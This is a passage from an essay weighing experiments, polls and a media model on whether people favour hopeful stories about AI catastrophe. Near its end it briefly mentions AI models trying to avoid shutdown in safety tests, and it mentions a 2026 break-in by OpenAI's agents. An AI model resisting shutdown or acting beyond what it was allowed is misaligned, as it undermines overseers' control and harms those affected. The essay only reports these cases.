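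Both pieces of advice moved people in the predicted direction. After the chain story, they chose blue 18 percentage points more often than after the other story. The effects were smaller than the theory predicts: someone who fully believed the chain story should have moved from 50% to 75% blue, but people who started near 50% moved by only about 10 points.

Some participants may have followed any advice they received. To check, Charles and Kendall also gave people the chain story alongside a table that did not contain the pattern. Almost half of the online participants still moved at least slightly toward the advice. But the results were very similar after excluding these people, so the stories seem to have worked partly because they fitted the data.

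The chain story influenced people's choices even when it was harmful. In another table, green led to "on" two thirds of the time and blue only one third, so the best policy was to choose blue 25% of the time. After hearing the chain story, many people chose blue more than half the time.

People also arrived at false stories without help. Before any advice, participants chose blue 57% of the time on average, and only a quarter chose it close to half the time. In a separate treatment, 201 people studied the same table and then wrote advice for others. About 15% described the chain and only 2% the other false story. They mostly followed their own advice, and people who later received it tended to make the same mistake. A misleading story about AI could likewise begin with someone who sincerely believes it.

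If people think more easily in causal chains, a story about AI in that form may have an advantage, but both supporters and opponents of a treaty can tell one. Supporters can say that a treaty stops the race and that stopping the race prevents disaster. Opponents can say that building quickly exposes faults early and that early repairs keep AI safe.

### Whether people choose the most hopeful story

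Charles and Kendall's results fit premise 3, the second half of the theory, less well. In the main table, someone who believes the chain story expects to earn 54 cents, someone who knows the truth expects 50, and someone who believes the other false story expects at most 49. If people chose the more hopeful story, they would have followed the chain story when they saw it next to a plain summary of the truth, but rejected the other false story in favour of the truth.

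People who saw both false stories chose policies between the two that the stories recommended. On average, the same happened when people saw the chain story next to the truth. When Charles and Kendall asked participants what they believed, 92% gave both stories some chance of being right. Outside the abstract task, 200 Democrats and Republicans read opposing stories about ten real topics, including gun rights, taxes and space exploration, and gave weight to both in 94% of cases.

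In the AI illustration, suppose someone gives each story a 50% chance of being right. She then expects pushing ahead to succeed 53% of the time, the average of 71% and 35%, and the same for slowing down. She is slightly too optimistic, but she has no reason to join either camp. If most people average stories like this, people's love of hope will split them into two rival camps much less than the model predicts.

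Ambuehl and Thysen tested the choice between stories more directly, with 414 participants at the University of Zurich. In each round, participants had to follow one of two advisers. The advisers had different diagrams linking an investment, a payoff and two other variables, and they recommended different amounts to invest. Participants could look at up to 18 charts of correlations to check whether either diagram was wrong. Typical payoffs went up to about 24 or 72 Swiss francs, depending on the group.

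Nearly three fifths of participants identified the correct diagram, apart from occasional random mistakes. Most of the others used the data at least partly. Only 3.8% of participants chose the adviser whose story implied the highest payoff if true. About 18% chose cautiously, for instance by following the adviser who would leave them better off if the other adviser was right.

In four of the rounds, both advisers were wrong, so people could find fault with every story. Eliaz and Spiegler suggest that people in this situation might fall back on the more hopeful story. An estimated 6% did so at low stakes and 12% at high stakes. Many more chose the adviser whose diagram contradicted the data in fewer places (61% at low stakes and 45% at high stakes).

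Participants in Zurich resisted false stories much better than those in Charles and Kendall's experiment. The Zurich charts may have helped, because each one showed a single correlation that people could compare with a diagram, while Charles and Kendall's participants had to find patterns in rows of symbols. The Zurich instructions also warned that an adviser's diagram could conflict with the data. Larger stakes are probably not the main reason, since tripling the payoffs in Zurich did not change how often people found the right diagram.

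The debate about AI catastrophe has no such charts, so the second part of Ambuehl and Thysen's study is more relevant. They removed the diagrams and the data, and told participants only that one of the two advisers was right. In the high-stakes version, following one adviser paid about 72 francs if he was right and 18 if he was wrong, compared with 48 and 42 for the other. About a third of participants now chose the first adviser, as premise 3 predicts, while two thirds chose the safer one.

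Even that third seems to have been largely confused. The screen showed each adviser's estimate of what the participant would earn by following him and by following his rival. To see what she would earn if her adviser was wrong, she had to look at the rival's estimates. When a second screen listed the two possible payoffs of each choice together, fewer than 10% chose the riskier adviser. Ambuehl and Thysen also included rounds in which one choice was better whichever adviser was right. About a quarter of participants failed to pick it with the first screen, and almost none failed with the second.

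In politics, people usually get their information in a confusing form. An advocate of fast AI development assumes her own story is true when she describes how well things will go under her policy and how badly under her opponents'. She has no reason to describe what her policy would do if her opponents were right. Some people with no particular preference for hopeful stories may therefore still follow the more hopeful one, because nobody has shown them what happens if it is false.

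People who do see this may become more cautious about AI than premise 3 suggests. If governments follow the engineers' story and it is false, the result could be catastrophe, whereas following a false treaty story would delay the new medicines. Someone who wants to avoid the worst case would therefore support the treaty even if she weren't sure it was needed. Someone whose worst fear is that a hostile country breaks the treaty and gets ahead would oppose it, also out of caution.

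These experiments are a limited test of a theory about politics. Participants earned less when they were wrong, and they learned their earnings at the end of the session, so they had little time to enjoy a hopeful belief. A voter's opinion about AI has almost no consequences for her, and she may hold it for years. The results show that people don't generally choose the most hopeful story when they have money at stake, but this is weaker evidence against premise 3 when the premise is applied to voters.

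### Hope and the feeling of control

Corazzini, Diamante and Maggian (2026), in *Are hopeful narratives more convincing?*, compared a story in which people control the result with one in which they don't. The 244 participants, mainly students in Venice, played a game against a computer. Each player had a ball with a symbol and a colour. The participant chose her symbol after seeing the computer's, and both colours were random. Either the symbols or the colours decided who won, with equal probability, and she didn't know which.

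All participants first saw nine example games that fitted both rules. The order of the examples drew attention to the symbols for one group and to the colours for a second, and it was random for a third. Corazzini and colleagues call the symbol rule the hopeful story because participants could choose their symbol. It was also more hopeful financially, since a participant who played well could expect to win about €3.33 per game under the symbol rule and about €0.67 under the colour rule.

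The order made no clear difference. In the first nine rounds, 73% of choices in the first group, 76% in the second and 72% in the third were consistent with believing the symbol rule. Those choices also made sense for someone who thought the two rules equally likely, so participants' reported beliefs are more informative. Across all three groups, 43% thought the symbol rule more likely, 26% thought the colour rule more likely, and 31% correctly said the two were equally likely.

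So people leaned overall toward the rule that gave them control, whichever story they heard, although most participants did not share this bias. This gives some support to the idea that fatalism is at a disadvantage, but it does not show that a hopeful story persuades people better than a fatalistic one. Changing the order of nine examples is a very weak way to tell a story, and a politician who argued openly for one rule might have had more effect. The experiment also can't separate a wish for control from a wish for money, because the same rule offered more of both.

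The bias disappeared when participants saw clear evidence. After the ninth round, they saw a game that fitted only one of the rules. Those who learned that their symbol was irrelevant corrected their beliefs, though some kept choosing for a while as if it mattered. People who overestimate what a treaty or a safety programme can do about AI are unlikely to see such conclusive evidence.

### What people will pay to hear

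Outside the laboratory, people usually decide for themselves what to read, and a taste for hope could influence that decision. Blesse, Gruendler and colleagues (2025), in *The Demand for Economic Narratives*, examined what people would pay for explanations of a possible recession. In late 2023, interest rates on American government bonds implied a 46% chance of a recession within a year. Blesse and colleagues asked 160 academic economists to explain why the risk was so high, then gave a broadly representative sample of 9,123 Americans various chances to receive or buy this information.

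On average, people were willing to pay $4.23 for the experts' most common explanation and $3.61 for the official forecast of how likely a recession was. Those who had already seen the forecast still offered $4.07 for the explanation, so they seem to have wanted to know the causes as well as the odds. Most buyers said they were personally interested or wanted to understand the economy, and a smaller number expected to gain financially.

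One group could choose between the consensus explanation, one from the most optimistic experts and one from the most pessimistic. Blesse and colleagues found that people chose mostly out of a desire for accuracy. If they had wanted to protect their existing views, they should have favoured the experts who shared their outlook. The main exception was a smaller share of pessimists, who seemed partly to be looking for support for what they already believed, which is motivated reasoning but has little to do with hope.

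People bought an explanation that was hardly comforting, namely that the central bank's tighter monetary policy was behind the danger of a recession. Those who read it became more likely to name this policy as the cause and understood recessions better, but they did not change their estimate of how likely a recession was. They also became less likely to think it was a good time for people to spend money, though they did not plan to spend less themselves. Many people, then, will pay for a causal story about a danger even when it gives them no reason to feel better.

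The comparison with AI is imperfect. A recession could put a reader out of work within months, and she could prepare by saving, so she had practical reasons to want an accurate account. The economists also explained the danger without recommending a policy, while people in Eliaz and Spiegler's model are attracted to a story combined with a remedy. A closer test would offer readers the treaty story, the engineers' story and the fatalistic runaway story, and record which one they choose. If premise 3 is right, the runaway story should attract the fewest readers.

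## What the public and policymakers believe, read and share about AI

Premise 3 is that people choose stories by how much hope they give, and premise 4 is that stories in which AI goes well give the most hope. If both are true and people find the engineers' story the most hopeful, most people should tell pollsters that AI poses little danger, but most Americans say the opposite.

### Concern and excitement

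The American polling organisation Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June how the "increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. It found that 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally.

In November 2021, when the wording was slightly different, 37% of respondents were more concerned than excited and 18% were more excited than concerned. Nearly all of the rise in concern came between December 2022 and August 2023, in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Since then, the share who are more concerned has stayed between 50% and 52%, although AI systems have become far more capable. Many people may have made up their minds in 2023. The question also doesn't measure how concerned people are, so the figures wouldn't change if someone who was already more concerned than excited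 became terrified.

In *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the polling company Gallup reports that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Only 9% think it does more good than harm.

Faverio and Kikuchi (2026), in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*, report that Americans are more concerned about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed. If people everywhere enjoy hope, that enjoyment can't explain why concern differs between countries.

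Age differences fit poorly with Caplin and Leahy's 2019 formula, in which people distort their beliefs more when they have more to lose. Young people have the most years ahead of them, so by this formula they should be the calmest. But Gallup found that 47% of adults under 30 think AI does more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024. They may have particular reasons to be pessimistic, such as fear of never getting a first job. The share of them who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a year.

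### Five questions about the end of humanity

Between a quarter and three quarters of Americans fear that AI will destroy humanity, depending on how pollsters ask. The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll published on 30 September. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports the lowest, from a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June. Three other polls fall in between. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults, and SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports a Yahoo News survey of 1,770 adults from October 2025. The third is a YouGov survey about technology in general.

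| Poll | Belief or feeling | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | Concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico, in Landymore | At least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | About two thirds |
| Yahoo News, in SmarterArticles | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| YouGov | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
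| The Argument, in Jain | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |

Some of the spread is easy to explain. People can be very concerned about something they think is unlikely, such as a 1% chance that their plane will crash. They also agree more readily that something *could* happen than that it *will*. It is harder to explain why twice as many people called the end of humanity likely in the Yahoo News survey as in Jain's. Perhaps "destroy humanity" sounds less final than "extinction", or perhaps many people have no settled opinion and react to small differences in wording.

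The September polls also followed a burst of alarming news. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Days later, according to SmarterArticles, a senior safety researcher said publicly that there was a more than one in ten chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years. Some of the worry in those polls may fade, but a year earlier the Yahoo News survey had already found a majority expecting the worst.

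In the Politico poll, only 22% thought the risk was very small or nonexistent. So the simple prediction, that most people will believe the danger is small because they would like it to be, is wrong for the United States. A weaker prediction, that people would be even more worried if the thought were less unpleasant, could still be true. These polls can't rule it out, because someone who is "somewhat concerned" could put the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand or at one in three, and nobody knows the correct figure to compare it with.

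People also have different dangers in mind. In the Yahoo News survey, 63% thought AI would probably become too advanced for humans to control, 10 points more than the share who thought it would destroy humanity. Some people therefore seem to expect that humanity will lose control of AI but survive. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents.

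### Worse for society than for oneself

Americans are less gloomy about their own future with AI than about society's. In *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey of 5,119 adults from February, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, while 31% expected a negative effect on themselves. Only 16% expected a positive effect on society, compared with 23% who expected one on themselves. The gap is wider for jobs. In a Quinnipiac poll from March, 70% expected AI to reduce job opportunities in general, while 30% feared that it would make their own jobs obsolete (*How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?*, Government Technology, 2026).

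When people expect AI to reduce the number of jobs but not to take their own, this may be wishful thinking, since people have most reason to want good news about themselves, but both expectations could also be accurate. If AI eliminated a fifth of all jobs, everyone would be right to expect fewer jobs, and four fifths of workers would be right to expect to keep theirs.

People who expect humanity to die out within their lifetimes must expect to die too, so they can't separate their own fate from everyone else's. If people especially protect beliefs about themselves, they should resist the idea of extinction more than the idea of job losses. More people do expect job losses (79% in Gallup's survey) than call extinction likely, but the evidence for job losses is also much easier to see.

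### Support for slowing down

Most Americans want AI development to slow down. The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research institute NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. Sixty-four percent said AI was developing too quickly in the United States, and 8% said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In the Quinnipiac poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted companies to slow down. Eighty-six percent would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this delayed progress.

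Fewer people support a complete halt. In the Politico poll, 48% agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify a pause. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. One reason may be that they also expect a lot from AI. A University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026) found that 65.9% thought AI in science and technology would let humanity push beyond its current limits.

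These opinions are close to the treaty story, in which AI is dangerous but rules can make it safe. If people choose stories that give them hope, they seem to find it in the treaty story, and a politician who wanted to please them would have no reason to play down the danger.

But the treaty story gives hope only to someone who expects the treaty to happen, and many Americans expect little from their government. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% had little or no confidence in its ability to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. If the Pew and Quinnipiac polls describe the same public, at least 40% of Americans both fear for human survival and doubt that their government can regulate AI, because the 73% who fear and the 67% who doubt add up to 140%.

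If one of them accepts the treaty story but gives the treaty only a one in five chance of adoption, she puts the chance of catastrophe at about 27%, not far below the one in three she would expect without a treaty. Switching to the engineers' story would make her feel much better and have almost no downside for her. People who stay in her position therefore count against premise 3, though they may still get some comfort from supporting the treaty, or may never have connected their belief in the treaty story with their doubt that the treaty will be adopted.

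### Worry without priority

In Jain's poll, 27% of voters thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, which leaves about 2% who thought it likely and included AI. Roughly 7% of the people who thought extinction likely put AI in their top two, compared with about 5% of everyone else, a difference that rounding could explain.

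A list with only two places is hard to get onto, but AI also ranked low on a longer one. Blue Rose Research (2026), an American polling firm, ranked AI 29th out of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen more than any other issue over the previous year.

Caplin and Leahy's original model can explain this combination better than models of wishful thinking. In that model, a person who can't do anything about a danger may keep an accurate estimate of it and avoid the subject. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, who brought up the film *Terminator* and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

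People might also ignore AI for reasons other than finding it painful to think about. A voter gains almost nothing by studying AI policy and has more immediate concerns, such as paying rent. If she trusts neither party on AI, the issue gives her no reason to prefer either. She may also not fully believe what she tells pollsters, since agreeing that humanity is doomed takes a second and commits her to nothing. Jain thinks the danger will stay theoretical to voters until they see AI affecting their lives, and that opinion could then change quickly.

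It is unclear whether most people feel much dread about AI. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American adults in spring how they felt about advances in AI, more chose "cautious" (54%) than "concerned" (47%), and people who are merely cautious have little distress to escape.

The two explanations make different predictions when learning about AI risk takes no effort. Suppose a worried voter is in a waiting room where a screen is about to show a short report on the subject. She has no reason to object if she usually ignores AI because she is busy, but if she ignores it because it upsets her, she should want to change the channel and might even pay a little to do so.

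### Experts, insiders and officials

In a 2024 Pew survey cited by The Next Web (2026), 56% of AI experts but only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

The experts know more about the technology, which is a reason to trust their answer. They also have more to gain from its success, and people who expected AI to go well were probably more likely to make a career of it. The survey can't show how much each of these factors explains their answer. Its question was also about AI's overall effect, so an expert could answer positively while putting the chance of catastrophe at one in twenty.

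People who have worked in the technology industry do not seem less afraid than adults in general that a technology will end the human race. In YouGov's survey about technology in general, 43% of them were concerned about this, compared with 41% of all adults. They were also more likely to say they were not concerned (51%, compared with 45%), because fewer of them were undecided. However, most people who have worked in technology are not AI researchers.

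Polls of ordinary adults don't measure what ministers and legislators believe, and officials do not always share the public's priorities. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump has opposed slowing AI down because China might gain an advantage. In the same poll, about 8 in 10 adults considered it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same of competition with China. Someone who thought AI very dangerous could still make Trump's argument if they believed that China would build it anyway, and less carefully. His opposition to a slowdown is therefore weak evidence that he finds the danger too unpleasant to believe in.

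### What a click shows

People's reading choices also reveal something about their tastes. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson et al., 2023) analysed thousands of experiments in which the American website Upworthy randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same story. The headlines appeared more than 370 million times and attracted about 5.7 million clicks. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, from about 154 clicks per 10,000 views to about 158. That increase is small for one reader but useful to a website with millions of readers.

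Positive words in Upworthy headlines attracted fewer clicks, the opposite of what we would expect if people chose news to feel hopeful. Words expressing sadness raised the click rate, but words expressing fear slightly lowered it, so readers did not simply prefer frightening news. The headlines were not about AI catastrophe, and Upworthy's readers may not be typical.

Clicking on an article is also weak evidence that the reader believes it. A reader may open one headed "AI could kill us all" because she is frightened, wants to laugh at it, or hopes to find the flaw in it. The September warnings spread widely, but 26% of people in the Politico poll thought AI leaders were warning of existential risk as a marketing stunt. This group had presumably heard the warnings and was not persuaded.

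A hopeful reader might click on more bad news than a neutral reader would, if she is looking for reasons to dismiss it. To find out whether readers want hope, researchers would need to record what readers believed before and after reading, as well as what they opened. People may also share a post without agreeing with it, so the number who shared Coxon's resignation post doesn't show how many agreed with him. Warnings that hardly anyone shared also go unnoticed.

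### How Germans misread evidence about AI

Hemesath and Tepe (2025), in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, tested belief more directly by showing German adults small tables comparing AI with humans and asking which performed better. In one table, clerks who processed parking permits had 348 satisfied applicants and 98 dissatisfied ones, while an AI system had 202 satisfied and 41 dissatisfied. The clerks satisfied more people, but the AI system did better because it satisfied 83% of its applicants, compared with 78% for the clerks.

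Some participants saw these figures with the labels swapped, so that the clerks did better. Others saw the same figures labelled "Municipality A" and "Municipality B", which gave them no reason to be biased. Everyone had first answered a standard set of questions about their feelings toward AI. The parking study had 1,692 participants. A second study, with 2,464 participants, used similar tables about the safety of self-driving cars and about predicting whether prisoners released early would commit another serious crime.

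Participants misread the tables in ways that suited their attitude toward AI. Compared with people who saw neutral labels, participants in the parking study were about 20 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer when it strongly matched their feelings, and more than 20 points less likely when it strongly contradicted them. So enthusiasts tended to think the AI system had done better when it had done worse, and people who disliked AI made the opposite mistake. Feelings about AI made no difference when the labels were neutral.

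The results for cars were similar. In the prisoner study, participants did worse when the correct answer contradicted their feelings, but no better when it matched them. Their views on whether the government should regulate AI more strictly had little effect, except in that study, where they lowered accuracy by up to 15 points when the correct answer was unwelcome.

A taste for good news can't easily explain mistakes in both directions. Everyone who uses the roads would benefit if self-driving cars had fewer dangerous faults than conventional cars. In one table, self-driving cars had such faults on 16% of test drives, compared with 25% for conventional cars, yet people who disliked AI were more likely to read the figures the wrong way round, which made the world look more dangerous than the evidence did. Some of them may hope AI will fail so that nobody forces it on them, but if the theory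 can explain either answer by assuming a different hope, it doesn't predict which answer people will give.

The study is limited as evidence about catastrophe because the figures were invented, participants faced no penalty for mistakes, and the tables described narrow systems doing ordinary jobs. Still, participants made these mistakes when the correct answer was in front of them. Readers could much more easily find what they expected in a report on whether future AI systems will stay under control.

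Officials may be no better than the public at overcoming this bias. Christensen and Moynihan, whose method Hemesath and Tepe adapted, found that politicians resisted attempts to correct it more than the general public did.

### Other reasons for calm

About a fifth of Americans see little or no risk from AI, and many more give it little attention. Hope could explain some of this, but so could several other things.

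Distrust is one reason, other than wanting comfort, that people might discount warnings about AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so they may not believe those leaders' warnings. But distrust can also make people more worried. CBS News (2026) found in May that 78% thought AI companies were trying to give themselves more power, which is a reason to fear what they build. Researchers could compare how people react to an executive's warnings and to the same executive's promises of new medicines. Someone who distrusts the executive will discount both, while someone who wants comfort will discount only the warnings.

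People may also be calm because they know little about AI. If so, they should become more worried as they learn. In Gallup's surveys, the share who considered themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026, and opinions have recently become more negative. Both trends fit this explanation, but the first relies on people's judgment of their own knowledge. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that Americans' actual knowledge of AI does not match their own estimate of it. A better test would be to offer calm people a free explanation of the risk. Those who are merely uninformed should accept it about as often as an explanation of any other subject, and some should change their minds. Those who are protecting a pleasant belief should decline more often, or read it and remain just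 as calm.

Daily use might reassure people too. An office worker who has used a chatbot for two years without trouble may conclude that AI is safe, although her experience is almost no evidence about more capable systems. In the February Pew survey, 30% of adults said that chatbots helped their productivity and 5% that they hurt it. Yet 48% of daily users told the Rutgers researchers that they were worried about AI. An Ipsos poll cited in RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* found that 63% of Americans were nervous about products that use AI, and that 63% expected to use AI tools more. Wishful thinking doesn't require experience with AI. If experience calms people, regular users should be calmer than otherwise similar people who have never tried a chatbot, and a bad experience should undo the effect.

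Rapid growth is hard to imagine. In Quinnipiac University's March poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a slight majority said that AI was developing faster than they had expected. An AI ability that doubles every six months will be four times as great after one year and about a thousand times as great after five. Someone who expects the first year's gain to repeat each year will predict that it becomes only 16 times as great after five years. A person who makes this mistake will underestimate future medicines as much as future dangers, whereas a wishful thinker should underestimate only the dangers.

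Party loyalty is another possible explanation. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023, compared with 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives in 2026. The Rutgers surveys found a similar split between late 2024 and August 2026, when confidence that AI will act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. A desire for hope doesn't easily explain this shift, because both groups would die in a catastrophe and neither came to value hope more during those two years. But a Republican president took office in that period. If loyalty explains the change, the parties should move back toward their old positions, or swap, when a Democrat next becomes president.

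Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies reasoning, found that political views had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI. Demographic characteristics together explained only 8% of the differences between people.

Some people have thought about the evidence and concluded that the risk is low. They are the hardest to tell apart from wishful thinkers, because both groups give the same answer and are likely to find fault with a paper that contradicts them. Thaler's method could help distinguish them. An experimenter could ask people to guess the percentage of safety tests in which a leading AI model tried to avoid being shut down, then show them a message saying the true figure is higher or lower and ask whether they trust it. Someone who expects few such cases because of the evidence has already allowed for that in her guess, so she should trust both messages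 equally. If she trusts "lower" more, something other than the evidence is influencing her. To find out whether that is hope or loyalty to her side, the experimenter could repeat the test with people who are alarmed about AI. Hope should make them trust "lower" more as well, while loyalty should make them trust "higher" more.

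## Who supplies hopeful and alarming stories about AI

According to Premise 5, those who address the public supply what it prefers, and so understate the risk. In Eliaz and Spiegler's 2026 model of news media, outlets that cater to a taste for hope may or may not play down a danger, depending on the causal stories available to them.

### Four explanations of success

In the model, an outlet supplies reports about present conditions and a story about what causes success or failure. It chooses the combination that gives its audience the most anticipatory utility, since hopeful people keep coming back. Software that promotes whatever holds people's attention could find the same combination without anyone at the outlet planning it.

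Eliaz and Spiegler's main example is about entrepreneurs, who are more likely to be first to market when demand is low, because fewer rivals compete. The same mathematics can describe AI. Suppose a country decides each year whether to build an advanced AI system under strict safeguards, at a cost of 20. In half of all years a breakthrough is within reach, and a powerful system that stays under control is worth 100. In ordinary years the system is too weak to be worth anything. Engineers keep control of a powerful system 45% of the time and of a weak one 90% of the time. If they fail, they switch it off and the country gets nothing for its money. (A real failure could be far worse, but this keeps the arithmetic simple.)

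The outlet can explain success in controlling AI in four ways. In the true story, control depends on how powerful the AI is and on whether the country makes the effort. In the "empowering" story it depends only on the effort, and in the "fatalistic" story only on how powerful the AI is. In the "denial" story it depends on neither. This is the closest to the engineers' story, in which AI stays safe whatever governments do.

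### Why slanted news needs a false story

Suppose first that the outlet can tell only the true story. If it reports breakthroughs honestly, the country builds a system in half of all years and expects to gain 45 − 20 = 25 each time, an average of 12.5 a year. Now suppose it also announces a breakthrough in half of the ordinary years. Readers know it does this, so they give each reported breakthrough a two-thirds chance of being real. This lowers their chance of the prize to two thirds of 45%, or 30%, and their expected gain to 30 − 20 = 10. They read such news in three quarters of all years, so their average expected gain falls to 7.5 a year.

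Eliaz and Spiegler prove that an outlet limited to the true story can never do better than to report fully and honestly, even if its readers care only about hope. Accurate news helps people choose well, and they enjoy the prospect of doing so. The proof assumes that hope is proportional to the gain people expect. A reader whose distress rises with the square of a danger's probability, like the woman who avoided the report on AI catastrophe, might still prefer an outlet that left her uninformed.

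Suppose the outlet keeps the slanted reports but tells the empowering story. Over 400 years, the country builds a system 300 times, in all 200 breakthrough years and 100 of the ordinary ones. Engineers keep control of 90 of the 200 powerful systems and 90 of the 100 weak ones, which is 60% overall. A reader who thinks only effort matters applies this 60% to powerful systems too. When she reads about a breakthrough, she puts the chance of the prize at two thirds of 60%, or 40%, and expects to gain 20, which averages 15 a year over the 400 years.

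| Average yearly gain that readers expect | True story | Empowering story |
|---|---|---|
| Honest reports | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Slanted reports | 7.5 | 15 |

The empowering story adds no hope when reports are honest, because the country then builds only powerful systems and the record shows the correct figure of 45%. Slanted reports fill the record with easy successes, which readers who believe the false story mistake for evidence about powerful systems. But hope falls if the outlet slants its reports too often, because each false announcement makes the next one less exciting. Hope is highest when the share of ordinary years is √((0.90 − 0.45)/0.20) − 1, or one half.

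Readers expect 15 a year but gain 7.5, less than they would have from an honest outlet. They also put the chance of losing control of a powerful system at 40% when it is 55%. AI coverage that worked like this would exaggerate how near breakthroughs are and treat the good behaviour of weaker systems as proof that safety work succeeds.

This works only because powerful systems are harder to control. If they were easier to control, perhaps because they could help with safety research, the outlet would do best to tell the truth.

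### Mixed audiences and competition

In this example, the denial and fatalistic stories fail when there is a single audience. People who think effort is useless don't try, so the record contains no successes to give them hope. If the audience is mixed, they can get that hope from other people's efforts.

Suppose that many companies each decide whether to build a system with safeguards. In a case that Eliaz and Spiegler work out, builders always succeed in ordinary years and succeed half the time in breakthrough years, and the cost of safeguards ranges evenly across companies from zero to the full value of the prize. If all managers knew the truth, the half with the lowest costs would build in breakthrough years. When many outlets compete for their attention, only a third build. The other managers prefer the fatalistic story. They see that a sixth of all companies end a breakthrough year with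 a powerful system under control, and assume that they have the same chance without paying for safeguards.

A real company could make a similar mistake. If most AI systems behave well because other companies work hard on safety, a manager who dislikes paying for safety work may conclude that AI systems would behave well without it.

Competition does make the reports honest, because a small outlet can't change the record by itself and so gains nothing by misleading its readers about breakthroughs. A single platform that controlled all the outlets would, in this case, announce a breakthrough every year. It would tell the empowering story to the 27% of managers with the lowest costs, who would always build, and the denial story to the rest, who never would. The two groups would hold opposite beliefs even though neither had received any information. Still, Eliaz and Spiegler find other cases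 in which some people are better off with the single platform, because always acting harms them less than never acting.

### How a taste for hope can produce alarm

The Upworthy experiments, in which negative words attracted clicks, seem to contradict a model in which audiences want hope. Eliaz and Spiegler reply that people may enjoy the drama of bad news and don't always mind when bad things happen to others. A report full of negative words may also imply that wrong decisions caused the harm, so better ones could prevent it.

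They also suggest that outlets may try to maximise the gap between how things look now and the future people hope for. Such an outlet would exaggerate present problems to make its remedy more attractive, like a news channel that inflates a threat to national security and recommends military action. In a 2024 draft, Eliaz and Spiegler had already noted that optimism in their sense is compatible with a grim picture of the present. When covering AI, an outlet of this kind would tell the treaty story.

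The theory is hard to refute if it can explain both calm and alarm. But it implies that alarming stories without a remedy should be rare, because they give nobody hope.

### Five influential texts

An investor, two heads of AI companies and two critics of the industry wrote some of the best-known texts about AI's future. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) and *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote *The Gentle Singularity* (2025). The researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

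| Text | Causal chain | Danger | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen, 2023 | People own and control AI, and it makes them more intelligent | AI will not decide to kill anyone | Let the free market decide |
| Amodei, 2024 | AI speeds up science and medicine, if people deal with the risks | Serious, but people can change the odds | Work on the risks |
| Altman, 2025 | AI speeds up research, wealth grows and people adapt | No figure | Solve alignment, then give everyone access |
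| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Training gives AI strange aims, and a superintelligent system defeats humanity | Near certain if anyone builds such a system | Ban it worldwide |
| Amodei, 2026 | Training has unpredictable results, some of them dangerous | Real but not inevitable | Transparency laws and limits on chip exports |

Only Andreessen tells a plainly reassuring story. He calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error", arguing that AI is code and has no more goals than a toaster does. On their firm's website, Andreessen and Casado (2023) summarize the essay in *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* and add that the free market should decide the future of AI. In his annotated copy of Andreessen's essay, the writer Alan Jacobs points out that Andreessen inconsistently describes AI as a patient and compassionate tutor when discussing its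 benefits but as mere code when discussing its dangers.

Andreessen also complained that people who fear AI offer no testable hypothesis. His own claim was partly tested in 2026, when a break-in by OpenAI's agents showed that an AI system doesn't have to be alive to do harm that nobody asked for.

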